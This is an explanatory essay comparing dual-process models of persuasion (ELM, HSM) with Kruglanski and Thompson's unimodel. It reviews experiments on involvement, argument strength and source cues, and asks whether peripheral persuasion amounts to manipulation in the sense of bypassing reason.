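# Central and peripheral routes to persuasion, and whether they mark the line between appealing to reason and bypassing it

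## Persuasion without careful thought and the idea of bypassing reason

Since the late 1970s, many psychologists who study how messages change people's attitudes have distinguished between thinking through the arguments in a message and responding to something simpler, such as the standing of the person who delivers it. Philosophers draw a distinction that looks very similar, between influence that engages a person's reason and influence that bypasses it, and some define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. If the two distinctions sort cases in the same way, a laboratory test of how people process a message also tests whether the message manipulates them. If they don't, a message could persuade people without careful thought and still treat them fairly, or prompt careful thought and still manipulate them.

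Suppose a university is considering requiring students to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before they graduate. One supporter points to other universities, where falling standardised test scores began to rise after the exam was introduced. Another mentions only that the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor, recommends it. Either supporter might win a student over, the first with evidence the student can weigh and the second with the commission's name. Both details come from an experiment reported in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981).

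### Attitudes, arguments and cues

The two supporters are trying to change an attitude, which in psychology means a person's overall evaluation of something, such as a car, a politician or an exam rule. Researchers usually measure attitudes on a rating scale. McKenna (2025) points out in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* that philosophers who write about persuasion mostly have beliefs and intentions in mind. The two literatures therefore do not always discuss the same change. An attitude can rest on beliefs, but also on feelings and past behaviour. In McKenna's example, someone may think well of a car because it is reliable or because they enjoy driving it. A message can therefore shift an attitude without changing any beliefs.

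Most of the other terms come from the elaboration likelihood model (ELM), a theory that the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out at length in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986). Elaboration is their word for thinking about the arguments in a message and relating them to what one already knows. Petty and Cacioppo imagine three listeners hearing the same message from the US Treasury Secretary in favour of a tax increase. The first goes to the library, consults tax lawyers, reworks the family's tax bill under the new rules and lists the pros and cons. The second backs the plan because the Secretary seems credible, and the third rejects it simply because it is a tax increase.

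In the ELM, attitude change takes the central route when it results from elaboration, and the peripheral route when it occurs with little elaboration, for example because of a cue. A cue is a feature, such as the source's expertise, that can change an attitude without thought about the arguments. The routes are the two ends of a continuum, and much persuasion falls somewhere between them. In Shelly Chaiken's related heuristic-systematic model (HSM), people judge messages by systematic processing, by simple rules such as "experts can be trusted", or by both at once. "Careful processing" is a convenient name for both central-route thinking in the ELM and systematic processing in the HSM.

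Whether something is an argument or a cue depends on the person. Petty and Cacioppo treat an argument as any information that bears on what a given person sees as the merits of the matter. They describe a cigarette advertisement that shows two riders in mountain country, with twenty reasons to buy the brand listed below. Smokers over fifty who worry about tar may study the list. Teenage smokers may care mostly about the image the brand gives them, which makes the riders relevant information, so the picture can persuade them by the central route. For older people who don't smoke, the same picture is just pleasant scenery. Teenagers who don't smoke may briefly warm to the brand because twenty reasons sounds like a lot.

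The peripheral route can also involve some thought. A listener may notice that a speaker is arguing against the speaker's own interests, conclude that the speaker must be honest, and agree. Petty and Cacioppo count this as peripheral because the listener has not assessed the arguments themselves. Effort usually rises with elaboration, but the central route is defined by thought about the merits of the issue.

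### The bypassing view of manipulation

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, last revised March 2026) surveys theories of manipulation. On one family of views, to manipulate people is to influence them without engaging their capacity to weigh reasons. A clear but imaginary example is a subliminal "Drink Coke" message that changes what people do without any input from their deliberation, though real subliminal advertising probably does not work that way. The view is appealing largely because manipulation contrasts with rational persuasion. Rational persuasion offers people reasons, so it seems that manipulation must work without involving their reasoning. Coercion differs from both because it interferes with a person's options, as when a threat attaches a penalty to refusing. Manipulation leaves the options alone and instead, in the words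 of the philosopher Joseph Raz, "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Noggle finds serious difficulties in defining manipulation as bypassing reason, but he sees something compelling in the thought that it is hostile to reason.

### The proposed match

The central route seems to engage reason, and the peripheral route seems to bypass it. McKenna quotes a definition of rational persuasion from the philosophers Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. One person must intend to get another to adopt an attitude only by giving reasons for it, and must succeed in doing so. The other person must adopt the attitude because they recognise some of those reasons. This last requirement reads almost like a description of the central route. A student who backs the exam because of the Carnegie name, without thinking about the arguments, seems not to meet it.

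Em Griffin's textbook *A First Look at Communication Theory* comes close to matching the two routes to the line between appealing to reason and bypassing it. Its chapter "Elaboration Likelihood Model" includes an ethical reflection on the work of Thomas Nilsen, a professor emeritus at the University of Washington. According to the chapter, Nilsen holds that persuasive speech is ethical to the extent that it maximises people's ability to choose freely. His model for this is courtship, in which a lover may plead but cannot force the answer. Griffin and co-authors infer that Nilsen would regard appeals that encourage elaboration by the central route as ethical. They, rather than Nilsen, apply his view to the ELM, and their argument starts from free choice, whereas the bypassing view starts from reason. Their inference also covers only the central route, and the same chapter advises persuaders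 to use cues when listeners are unable or unwilling to elaborate, though it warns that the effects will probably be fragile.

Teaching materials also contain the idea that peripheral persuasion bypasses thinking. *Chapter 6*, the persuasion chapter of an open textbook from the University of Minnesota Libraries, presents the two routes alongside the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast, intuitive System 1 and slow, logical System 2. It describes the simple rules of the HSM as shortcuts that "bypass the need for deep thinking". Bypassing the need for deep thought is milder than bypassing reason, but the two are easy to confuse. Petty and Cacioppo had resisted a related confusion in 1986, insisting that "peripheral" does not mean "automatic", since a person may deliberately search for a rule that settles the matter.

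Researchers who test AI systems now use a version of the same contrast. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) report nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. They say rational persuasion works through facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence that people can scrutinise. They define manipulation as deliberately circumventing or depreciating people's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting cognitive heuristics, or rules of thumb. The peripheral route, as psychologists describe it, also consists largely of relying on rules of thumb. On a broad reading of the definition, anyone who cites a prestigious commission to win over an inattentive audience would be suspected of manipulation.

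### Two claims inside the match

The match contains two claims, and either could be false while the other stands:

- Careful processing is always reasoning.
- Reliance on cues is never reasoning.

If careful processing is always reasoning, then anyone who thinks hard about a message has responded to reasons, whatever prompted the thinking and however biased it was. The claim that relying on cues is never reasoning is at least as strong. In their 1981 paper, Petty and colleagues place on the peripheral route a person who changes their attitude simply because an expert endorses a position, without thinking about the issue. The claim therefore implies that plain deference to experts is never reasoning, though a large share of what most people think about medicine or bridges rests on it.

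Petty and Cacioppo don't equate the central route with rationality or the peripheral route with irrationality. They compare the routes to two students taking a multiple-choice exam. The first, who represents the central route, has studied hard and relates each question to what they remember of the subject, but may still reason illogically or answer wrongly. The second doesn't know the material and relies on patterns, such as "a" seldom being the correct answer. Petty and Cacioppo write that this student's choices are not necessarily irrational, though the rules behind them are sometimes specious.

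In *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, the argumentation scholar Daniel O'Keefe finds reassurance in the evidence for the central route, because it suggests that people are at least sometimes swayed by "the force of the better argument". But he denies that persuasion by the peripheral route is intrinsically non-rational. Nobody has time to examine every issue, and it can make sense to trust a specialist. McKenna instead doubts the link between the central route and reason, because listeners may accept a message full of arguments because it suits their politics, or may weigh its arguments in a biased way.

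### How a persuasion experiment works

Psychologists cannot directly observe a person weighing an argument, so they vary features of a message or its setting, see which of them affect attitudes, and infer the route from the results.

In the exam study, 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri listened to a recording in favour of the exam, believing that they were rating its broadcast quality. Petty and colleagues told half the students that the recording was based on a report from the Carnegie Commission, and the other half that it was based on a report by a class at a local high school. Half heard strong arguments, with statistics and other data. The rest heard weak arguments that relied on quotations and personal opinion (for example, a friend of the author's had taken such an exam and now held a prestigious academic post). The study also varied involvement, meaning how much an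 issue or a judgment matters to the person receiving the message. Some students read that the changes would come the following year, when the exam could affect them, and others read that the changes would come in ten years. Each student received one of the eight possible combinations.

Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, criticise earlier researchers for comparing people who already cared about an issue with people who did not. Such groups also tend to differ in how much they know and how extreme their views are, so any of these differences could explain the result. Assigning people to groups at random tends to even out these differences. The three researchers did this in a study of a magazine advertisement for an invented disposable razor, with 20 students in each of eight groups. To raise involvement, they told some students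 that the razor would soon be on sale locally and that they could choose a razor as a gift. The others expected a gift from a different product category and did not expect the razor to be sold locally in the near future.

To measure attitudes in the exam study, Petty and colleagues had the students rate comprehensive exams on four nine-point scales, such as good to bad and foolish to wise. The students also rated their agreement with the proposal from 1 to 11. The researchers converted both measures to a common scale and averaged them. Another 18 students gave their attitudes without hearing any message, which provided a baseline.

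The central predictions in both studies concern interactions. An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on another. Some invented numbers show how to read one. Suppose that students who expect the exam in ten years average 8 on the 11-point scale after a message from the Carnegie Commission, and 5 after the same message from the high-school class. Expertise is worth 3 points to them. Suppose that students who expect the exam next year average 7 and 6, so that expertise is worth only 1 point. The interaction is the difference between those differences:

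(8 − 5) − (7 − 6) = 2

If the students who expect the exam next year had averaged 6 and 3 instead, they would have liked the proposal less at both levels of expertise, but expertise would still have raised their average by 3 points, so there would be no interaction. Researchers then check whether chance could easily account for the result. By convention, they call it statistically significant when p is below .05, meaning that a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur less than one time in twenty if there were no real interaction.

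Petty and colleagues found two interactions in the exam study. The source's expertise made more difference when the exam was ten years off, and the quality of the arguments made more difference when it was due next year. The interaction with expertise was only just significant at the conventional level (F = 3.92, p < .05), while the one with argument quality was more clearly significant (F = 6.05, p < .02). The natural interpretation is that students with a stake in the outcome thought about the arguments, and those without one relied on the source. The design supports this interpretation because the strong and weak messages were equally long and each contained eight arguments, so students could not have preferred the strong version merely because it was longer or had more arguments.

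As O'Keefe stresses, dual-process theories predict that argument quality matters less when people think little, and that a credible source matters less when they think a lot, but not that either stops mattering. "Strong" also has a narrower meaning in these experiments than in logic. Petty and colleagues took their strong arguments from a pool that had drawn mostly favourable thoughts from a test group. The interaction is therefore good evidence that students with a stake in the issue responded to the content of the message, but much weaker evidence that they judged it well.

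## Three models of how messages change attitudes

By the 1970s, experiments on persuasion had produced many conflicting results. Expert sources sometimes persuaded people better than inexpert ones, sometimes made no difference and sometimes did worse. According to *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, nearly every other variable had a similar record. Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model (ELM) and Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model (HSM), which emerged independently, both explain these conflicts by how much people think. In *Persuasion by a Single Route*, Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) agree that the amount of thinking matters but deny that there are two kinds of persuasion.

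### The elaboration likelihood model, step by step

Petty and Cacioppo begin with the premise that people want to hold correct attitudes, because mistaken ones tend to serve them badly. Following the psychologist Leon Festinger, Petty and Cacioppo deny that an evaluation can be correct in an absolute sense. They suspect that people regard an attitude as correct when it seems good for their physical or psychological well-being.

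How much people elaborate on a message depends on their motivation and ability. Involvement raises motivation, as does a high "need for cognition", psychologists' term for enjoying complex thought. Distraction, an unclear message and ignorance of the topic lower ability. The central route requires both motivation and ability. A patient who badly wants to understand a leaflet written for specialists may have to rely on the hospital's reputation, but could take the central route later if someone explained the terms.

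When motivation and ability are both high, listeners elaborate on the message and produce their own thoughts about it. If these thoughts are mostly favourable and the listener retains them, the attitude moves towards the position in the message. If they are mostly unfavourable, it moves away. Petty and Briñol (2008), in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*, point out that people can learn what a message contains without changing their attitudes, and vice versa. When motivation or ability is missing, or when the thoughts don't clearly favour either side, a cue may still shift the attitude. Without a cue, the old attitude stays or comes back.

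People can think hard about a message and still be biased. Petty and Cacioppo compare a couple looking for their first mortgage with parents deciding whether their children are delinquents. Both pairs could be on the central route. The couple want the best loan and don't mind which bank offers it, so their elaboration will probably be fairly objective. The parents have a strong interest in one answer, so their thinking is more likely to lean towards it.

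As elaboration increases, arguments influence the attitude more and cues influence it less. This trade-off is gradual because the routes are the ends of a continuum. Someone half-listening to a speech may respond a little to its best argument and a little to the speaker's title.

Petty and Cacioppo's last postulate is that attitudes changed by the central route last longer, predict behaviour better and resist opposing messages better than attitudes changed by the peripheral route, even when the same message produces the same amount of change. People who weigh the arguments go back repeatedly to what they know about the issue, which connects that knowledge and makes the attitude and the reasons for it easier to recall. Someone persuaded by the peripheral route may consult that knowledge only once. People who sense that they thought hard may also be more confident in the result. Enough repetition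 can make a cue-based attitude last too, and Petty and Cacioppo mention political posters and repeated advertisements as ways of reminding people of the cue.

### How one feature can play several roles

A single feature of a message, such as the picture in the cigarette advertisement, can be a cue for one person and an argument for another. It can also affect how much people think about the message.

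A speaker's physical attractiveness can affect persuasion in three ways. Listeners who are giving the topic little thought may agree because they like the speaker, in which case attractiveness is a cue. Listeners who haven't decided whether the message deserves attention may pay attention because of who is talking. In a 1983 experiment by Puckett and colleagues, which Kruglanski and Thompson describe, an attractive source increased agreement when the arguments were strong and reduced it when they were weak, because attractiveness made people look more closely. If the speaker is promoting a beauty cream, careful listeners may also treat the speaker's skin as evidence that the cream works.

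A source's reputation for trustworthiness can reduce scrutiny of its message. Petty and Briñol report that people processed a message more carefully when its source's trustworthiness was in doubt than when it was clear. When people are thinking hard about a message, the source may also influence how they interpret the arguments or how much confidence they place in their own thoughts.

The number of arguments works in a similar way. People who are unwilling or unable to think about a message may just count its arguments and agree more when there are more of them. Adding weak arguments therefore makes the message more persuasive to them but less persuasive to people who evaluate each argument.

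A theory in which any feature can raise or lower persuasion risks explaining every result after the fact. The ELM avoids this problem only if researchers can establish how much people are thinking before deciding which role a feature played. This is fairly easy when an experimenter can make a topic matter a great deal or distract people heavily, but harder when people are thinking a moderate amount, because the source might then affect how much they think.

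The roles depend on what the receiver does, so nobody can tell the route from the text alone. Petty and Cacioppo illustrate this with a study by Snyder and DeBono (1985), who showed people advertisements for several products, including a flavoured coffee called Irish Mocha Mint. One version promised to "make a chilly night become a cozy evening". The other, with the same picture of a couple in a candlelit room, described the blend of coffee, chocolate and mint. People who care a lot about the impression they make in company were willing to pay more for products with image advertisements like the first, while people who care less about it were willing to pay more for products whose advertisements described their qualities. Snyder and DeBono took both groups to be on the central route, and Petty and Cacioppo agree, since each group seemed to be assessing what it considered important about the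 product. On this reading, it would be wrong to classify the image advertisement as peripheral for the first group.

### The heuristic-systematic model

The simple rules that Chaiken (1980) described come from experience. Because experts are usually right, people learn to infer that the next expert they meet is probably right. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, treat such a rule like any other stored knowledge. It has an effect only if it comes to mind and the person considers it reliable. People may apply it deliberately or without noticing.

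Two principles determine how far people go beyond their rules. According to the least effort principle, people prefer the less demanding mode, other things being equal. According to the sufficiency principle, they keep thinking until they are as confident in their judgment as they want to be. The quantity that matters is a gap:

confidence gap = desired confidence − actual confidence

Suppose that someone buying a phone case would be content with 60 on a 100-point scale of confidence, and a friend's recommendation takes them to 65, so they buy it. If the same friend recommends a heart surgeon, the person may want to reach 95, and will read about success rates to try to close the 30-point gap. A gap can also appear when confidence falls. If the buyer learns that the friend earns a commission on phone cases, their confidence may drop to 40, and even this small purchase will take some thought.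 A buyer who has no time or doesn't understand the subject will remain less confident than they want to be.

Maheswaran and Chaiken tested the principle in 1991. Participants with an important task processed the message systematically in every condition. Those with an unimportant task did so only when its content conflicted with what they had been led to expect. The second result is more informative because the importance of the task alone cannot explain it.

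Chaiken at first assumed that people wanted accurate judgments, and later added two other motives. Defence motivation is the wish to protect an attitude that matters to one's interests or identity. Impression motivation is the wish to express attitudes that other people will accept. Either motive can direct both heuristic and systematic processing. A defence-motivated person may invoke "experts know best" when an expert agrees with them and "outsiders can't be trusted" when an expert disagrees, usually while believing they are open-minded.

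Impression motivation can also bias careful thought. In a 1996 study that Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe, Chen and colleagues told participants that they would discuss with a partner whether broadcasters should report election returns while polls are still open. Beforehand, participants read short scenarios that got them thinking about either finding a valid opinion or getting along with people. Everyone then read a balanced essay on the question. Those thinking about getting along ended up much closer to the partner's supposed view. Both groups had listed the same number of thoughts about the issue, so the difference lay in the direction of their thinking.

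### Running both modes at once

In the HSM, a person can follow a rule and study the arguments at the same time. Chaiken and colleagues describe three ways in which the modes can combine:

- Attenuation: systematic processing turns up information that contradicts the cue, and the cue loses some or all of its effect.
- Additivity: cue and content point the same way, and each moves the attitude separately.
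- Bias: the cue creates an expectation that colours how people read the arguments, especially ambiguous ones.

Chaiken and Maheswaran found all three in a 1994 experiment on a fictitious answering machine, the XT-100. They told some participants that only a few people were taking part, that each opinion would count heavily and that the machine would be sold in their area. They told the others the opposite. The product description came either from *Consumer Reports*, a credible source, or from a promotional pamphlet by the retailer Kmart. Its arguments were strong, weak or a mixture of the two.

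Participants who thought their opinions unimportant followed the source and ignored the arguments. Those who thought their opinions important responded to whether the arguments were strong or weak, and when source and arguments conflicted, only the arguments affected their attitudes. When the two agreed, the source also affected attitudes, and participants' thoughts about the product did not explain this effect. When the arguments were mixed, the source biased those thoughts in its own direction and also affected attitudes directly.

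Careful thinkers may also examine the cue itself. Chaiken and Ledgerwood report a 1998 study in which Darke and colleagues told college students, without offering any arguments, that 80 per cent of students supported, or opposed, comprehensive exams. The figure came from a poll of either ten students or 1,000. Students whom the exam would not affect followed the majority whatever the size of the poll. Those who might have to sit it also relied on the majority view, but they gave more weight to the large poll, which is sensible because eight students out of ten could easily be a fluke.

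Kruglanski and Thompson, comparing the models in detail, find that the ELM's two routes can co-occur, but that the more one contributes, the less the other does. Chaiken and Ledgerwood overstate the contrast when they say that the routes are mutually exclusive in the ELM. In the HSM, the modes can vary independently. Having a stake in an issue can even strengthen heuristic processing, because it brings relevant rules to mind and makes people search harder for cues. Chaiken's heuristic mode consists of applying rules, whereas the peripheral route also includes conditioning, in which repeated pairing with something pleasant or unpleasant changes an attitude without any rule.

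### Kruglanski and Thompson's single route

Kruglanski and Thompson call their theory the unimodel. They argue that cues and arguments are "functionally equivalent types of evidence", and that people get from either to a conclusion by the same if-then reasoning. In their example, an environmental specialist, Dr Smith, says that the use of freon in household appliances destroys the ozone layer and that governments should therefore prohibit it. Two listeners might reason as follows:

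- If something thins the ozone layer, it should be illegal. Freon thins the ozone layer. So freon should be illegal.
- If an expert offers an opinion, it is valid. Dr Smith is an expert. So Dr Smith's opinion about freon is valid.

Psychologists would normally place the first listener on the central route and the second on the peripheral one, though the first probably still takes Dr Smith's word for the chemistry. Kruglanski and Thompson think both listeners use the same process but reason from different premises. They compare arguments and cues to tablets and caplets of the painkiller Tylenol. A given tablet may contain a bigger dose than a given caplet, but the drug works the same way in both.

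If so, the many experiments in which arguments and cues have different effects need another explanation. Kruglanski and Thompson reviewed 13 prominent ELM and HSM studies and found that in every one, the cue seemed easier to process than the arguments and never came after them. In the 1981 exam study, which is typical, students got a brief description of the source and then heard eight developed arguments. Students with a stake in the exam may have been willing to work through the long, late material, while the rest may have relied on whatever was short and came first. That would produce the same results even if it didn't matter which part was about the source and which was about the exam.

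Thompson, Kruglanski and Spiegel used a long cue so that they could separate the type of information from its difficulty. In the first of four experiments, students at the University of Maryland read a one-page résumé of David Whittaker and then his letter in favour of comprehensive exams. Half read that he had worked on university curricula, and half that he had worked on physical education for primary-school children. Everyone read the same letter, which contained two strong arguments and four fairly weak ones. Some students read that the exam might be introduced at their own university the next year, and others that it might be introduced at universities in the Midwest.

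On a scale from −4 to 4, students at no risk of sitting the exam rated it −0.54 after the expert's letter and −0.01 after the inexpert's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students who might have to sit it rated it 0.22 after the expert's letter and −0.95 after the inexpert's. Expertise had a larger effect on the involved students (F = 4.78, p < .05), whereas in the 1981 study it had a larger effect on the uninvolved ones.

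In the second experiment, the exam might affect all the students, and half of them had to keep a nine-digit number in mind while reading. Expertise increased persuasion only among students without this distraction. The third experiment added a version that replaced the long résumé with two sentences totaling about 50 words. With this short version, distraction no longer weakened the effect of expertise.

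In the fourth experiment, 174 students read two one-sentence arguments and then six longer ones, with no source cue. The researchers varied the strength of each set separately. The strength of the short arguments had more effect on students with little at stake, as cues had in earlier research, while the strength of the long arguments had more effect on those with a lot at stake.

The table gives the differences between the average attitudes Kruglanski and Thompson report. A positive number means students liked the exam more after an expert source than after an inexpert one, or after strong arguments than after weak ones.

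| Information that varied | Low involvement or distraction | High involvement without distraction |
|---|---|---|
| Long résumé (experiment 1) | −0.53 | 1.17 |
| Long résumé (experiment 2) | −0.74 | 1.45 |
| Long résumé (experiment 3) | −1.08 | 1.86 |
| Short description of source (experiment 3) | 1.86 | 1.09 |
| Short early arguments (experiment 4) | 1.27 | 0.20 |
| Long later arguments (experiment 4) | 0.08 | 1.61 |

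The pattern fits the unimodel well in the right-hand column and less well in the left. If distracted students had merely failed to take in the long résumé, the expert should have persuaded them about as much as the non-expert did. In the third experiment the expert persuaded them less, a difference close to conventional significance (p < .06) that Kruglanski and Thompson do not explain. In the fourth experiment the short arguments always came first, so either their brevity or their position could explain their effect. The interaction between the short arguments and involvement was also only just significant (F = 3.99).

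### The case for keeping two processes

A defender of the older models can explain the first three experiments as biased elaboration. Whittaker's letter mixed strong and weak arguments, and the XT-100 study had shown that a credible source biases how people read that kind of message.

Kruglanski and Thompson anticipated the objection. They gave students three minutes to list what they had thought while reading, and independent judges sorted these thoughts by topic. General thoughts about the exam, together with new arguments that students came up with themselves, explained how the effect of the long résumé changed with involvement or distraction, but thoughts about the arguments in the letter did not. Kruglanski and Thompson conclude that this was not central or systematic processing as researchers had measured it, which was by thoughts about the arguments in the message.

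That reply is weaker than it looks because, according to Petty and Cacioppo, elaboration typically leads people to generate information that the message did not contain. Students who read an impressive résumé and then think of new reasons for the exam are therefore elaborating, even though the source has biased their thinking. Moreover, when the description of Whittaker was short, thoughts about the letter's own arguments did explain the effect of expertise, as one would expect from the dual-process models.

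The ELM's broad notion of an argument also helps its defenders. Petty and Briñol write that when people think carefully, they examine everything that comes to mind, including the source and their own mood, as a possible reason for or against. So the ELM can accommodate a résumé that persuades only attentive readers. But "argument" then covers a great deal. The line between the routes also comes to depend more on how people handle information than on what the information is about, which Kruglanski and Thompson would welcome.

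In a note on the unimodel, Petty and Briñol answer by defending the usefulness of their classification, which distinguishes "qualitatively different steps" in forming a judgment. The padded message is an example. Someone who counts nine arguments and someone who assesses them have the same information, but adding a tenth, weak argument will push them in opposite directions. Kruglanski and Thompson can redescribe this as two people applying different rules to the same evidence. They say much the same about all the multiple roles in the ELM, which they consider fully compatible with the unimodel. But a persuader deciding whether to add the tenth argument still needs to know whether the listener will count the arguments or assess them, and the ELM at least ties this to motivation and ability.

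Chaiken's side can point out that the HSM already predicted part of the new result. Chaiken and colleagues wrote in 1989 that personal relevance can enhance heuristic processing, so an involved student who takes more notice of Whittaker's credentials fits their model. Chaiken and Ledgerwood still describe two modes, and they support the distinction by pointing to the difference between direct and indirect effects. In the XT-100 study, the source sometimes changed attitudes directly, without changing what people thought about the product, and sometimes indirectly, by changing those thoughts. Kruglanski and Thompson answer that attenuation, additivity and bias should also occur between two arguments, or between two cues, so finding them does not show that two modes are at work. That claim is testable, but their four experiments did not test it.

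In slides entitled *Appreciation and Override Processes in Attitude Change* (2020), Kruglanski still presents the unimodel as consistent with the dual-process models on the amount of processing but opposed to their division of processing into kinds. The experiments give good reason to stop assuming that source information is easy to process and arguments are hard, but they don't settle whether all persuasion works through inference. Kruglanski and Thompson acknowledge that the unimodel would be less general if some attitudes change by association alone, though they doubt that psychologists have established a separate associative system. Conditioning, which may work by such association, is also the hardest case for anyone who argues that the peripheral route doesn't bypass reason because cues are evidence.

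### Describing persuasion without grading it

All three models describe how people come to hold attitudes, and none sets a standard for how they should. Central-route thinking can go wrong, and so can reasoning from "evidence" in the unimodel's sense. Kruglanski and Thompson count information as evidence if a person's existing beliefs make it relevant to a conclusion for that person. A devout person may find a religious text more relevant than a flawless secular argument, and someone who distrusts all institutions may prefer a faulty argument to an expert's word. One of their examples of such a belief is "all professors are disorganized". A person who applies it to a new colleague is reasoning from evidence in this sense, and may well be wrong.

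The book chapter *Probabilistic Persuasion* nevertheless objects that dual-process theories equate heuristic processing with irrationality. But in a personal history of the HSM, Chaiken and Ledgerwood explain that Chaiken introduced the label "accuracy motivation" to emphasise that both modes serve the same motive, "rather than one being rational and the other irrational".

The critics have some support, because Chaiken and Ledgerwood also write that systematic processing maximises the quality of judgments and heuristic processing their efficiency. This is plausible as a generalisation about people with enough time and knowledge. It is less safe to assume about someone who works through a technical dispute with little background and overrules a reliable specialist. Whether the rule "trust experts" would have served that person better depends on how often such specialists are right compared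 with that person, which experiments on attitude change do not usually measure.

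## Experiments that turn careful processing up or down

Kruglanski and Thompson agree with the ELM and the HSM that people think more about a message when they have a reason to and are able to. In a laboratory, psychologists can give students a reason to think by telling them that a new rule will affect them, or make thinking harder by playing a loud conversation while they read. They then compare how well strong and weak arguments persuade the students, using a test group's reactions to judge which arguments are strong.

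### The exam study, group by group

In the 1981 exam study, some students learned that a compulsory exam might begin the next year, and others that it might begin in ten years. Petty and colleagues report the average attitude in each of the eight groups in standard units. Zero is roughly the average for the whole study, and a difference of 1 is roughly one standard deviation, a measure of how far individual answers typically are from the average.

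| Arguments | Carnegie, next year | High-school class, next year | Carnegie, in ten years | High-school class, in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

The effect of argument strength is the gap between strong and weak arguments, averaged over the two sources:

Next year: (1.02 + 1.19) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.10

In ten years: (0.15 + 0.52) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.34

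The effect of expertise is the gap between the two sources, averaged over strong and weak arguments:

Next year: (0.03 + 0.20) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.12

In ten years: (0.52 + 0.89) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.71

Having a stake in the exam roughly tripled the effect of argument strength and cut the effect of the source's expertise to about a sixth. Students with a stake liked the exam far more after strong arguments from the high-school class than after weak arguments from the Carnegie Commission. Students without a stake liked it more after the weak Carnegie arguments, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

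The 18 students who heard no message averaged −0.18. Only two of the eight groups were significantly more favourable than that, and both consisted of students with a stake who had heard strong arguments. Among students without a stake, the two Carnegie groups averaged about 0.5 above this baseline and the two high-school groups about 0.2 below it. The source clearly affected these students' attitudes. The evidence that the Carnegie name made them more favourable than hearing no message would have is weaker, and Petty and colleagues collected the baseline about two years after the main experiment.

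Students also rated how qualified the author was, on a scale from 1 to 11. The average was 6.8 among those who believed the report came from the Carnegie Commission and 5.7 among those who believed it came from the high-school class. The quality of the arguments made a bigger difference, with average ratings of 7.6 from students who heard strong arguments and 4.9 from those who heard weak ones. Students apparently judged the author's competence partly by the arguments, which is reasonable when a listener knows little else about a source. But this makes the effects of source and argument harder to separate, since some students may have agreed partly because the arguments made the author seem competent. They rated the author after reporting their attitudes, so it is unclear which judgment they formed first.

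"High involvement" was also fairly modest in this study, since even students in the next-year condition were far from sure that the exam would affect them. On average, they rated the likelihood that the university would introduce it while they were there at 5.5 out of 11, compared with 2.7 in the ten-year condition.

Petty and colleagues could rule out the simple explanation that involved students just remembered more of the arguments. Students recalled an average of 4.2 of the strong arguments and 3.2 of the weak ones, but involvement made no difference to recall, and students who remembered more did not agree more. Petty and colleagues conclude that argument strength affected attitudes through how students evaluated the arguments rather than how well they remembered them. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the pattern of attitudes and did not measure the students' thoughts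 directly.

### The razor advertisement

A single exam proposal is a narrow basis for a theory of persuasion, and an earlier attempt to extend the finding to advertising had partly failed. In 1980, Petty and Cacioppo tested a shampoo advertisement, expecting the endorsers' attractiveness to matter mainly to students with little interest in the product. It mattered just as much to interested students. Petty and Cacioppo suggested afterwards that students had taken the endorsers' hair as evidence that the shampoo worked.

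For the 1983 razor study, Petty and colleagues therefore wanted endorsers who would not count as evidence of the razor's quality. They chose a golf star and a tennis star, after preliminary tests in which most people considered celebrity irrelevant to the merits of a disposable razor. Some students saw these stars, and others saw ordinary middle-aged people from Bakersfield, California. The strong arguments in one version of the advertisement were that the razor had a ribbed handle that would not slip and gave twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor. The weak arguments in the other version were that the razor floated, came in various colours and was designed with the bathroom in mind.

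The 160 students looked through a booklet of 12 advertisements, ten of them real, and then rated the razor on scales from −4 to 4. The effects in the table below come from the group averages in the two studies, which used different scales, so their sizes are comparable only within each study.

| What varied | High involvement | Low involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Exam study: strong versus weak arguments | 1.10 | 0.34 |
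| Exam study: Carnegie versus high-school source | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Razor study: strong versus weak arguments | 3.12 | 0.86 |
| Razor study: celebrities versus ordinary people | −0.22 | 1.11 |

The razor results are clearer. Involvement had a large interaction with argument strength (F = 18.47, p < .0001) and a significant one with the endorsers (F = 5.94, p < .02). Argument strength also significantly affected the uninvolved students, so even they had taken in some of the advertisement's claims. The celebrities made the uninvolved students like the razor more, but endorsers had no significant effect on how likely students said they were to buy one.

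A reviewer suggested that involved students might have been too busy with the arguments to take in the endorsers. Petty and colleagues replied that students went through the booklet at their own pace, and that involved students recognised and liked the celebrities at least as much as the others did. The involved students had noticed the celebrities but didn't let them affect their view of the razor. This also suggests that motivation explained the difference between the groups, since all the students had the time and ability to read a short advertisement.

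This experiment also lacks direct evidence of the students' thinking. Petty and colleagues asked them to list the thoughts they had while looking at the advertisement, but the students listed barely more than one thought each about the product, regardless of their involvement, the arguments or the endorsers. Petty and colleagues attribute this to the delay, since the students listed their thoughts only after seeing all 12 advertisements.

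### When the number of arguments is a cue

The text of a message can supply cues too. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) varied the number of arguments in a message. Petty and colleagues objected that people can notice a message has many arguments without thinking about any of them.

Petty and Cacioppo (1984) tested this possibility in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, using messages with three or nine arguments. Students with little at stake agreed more with the nine-argument messages. For students with more at stake, the quality of the arguments mattered more than their number. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, link the first result to a rule of thumb that length implies strength.

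The rule has some basis, since someone who can list nine reasons for a proposal has often looked into it more than someone who can list three. But it is easy to exploit, because a writer can add poor reasons to a message with very little effort.

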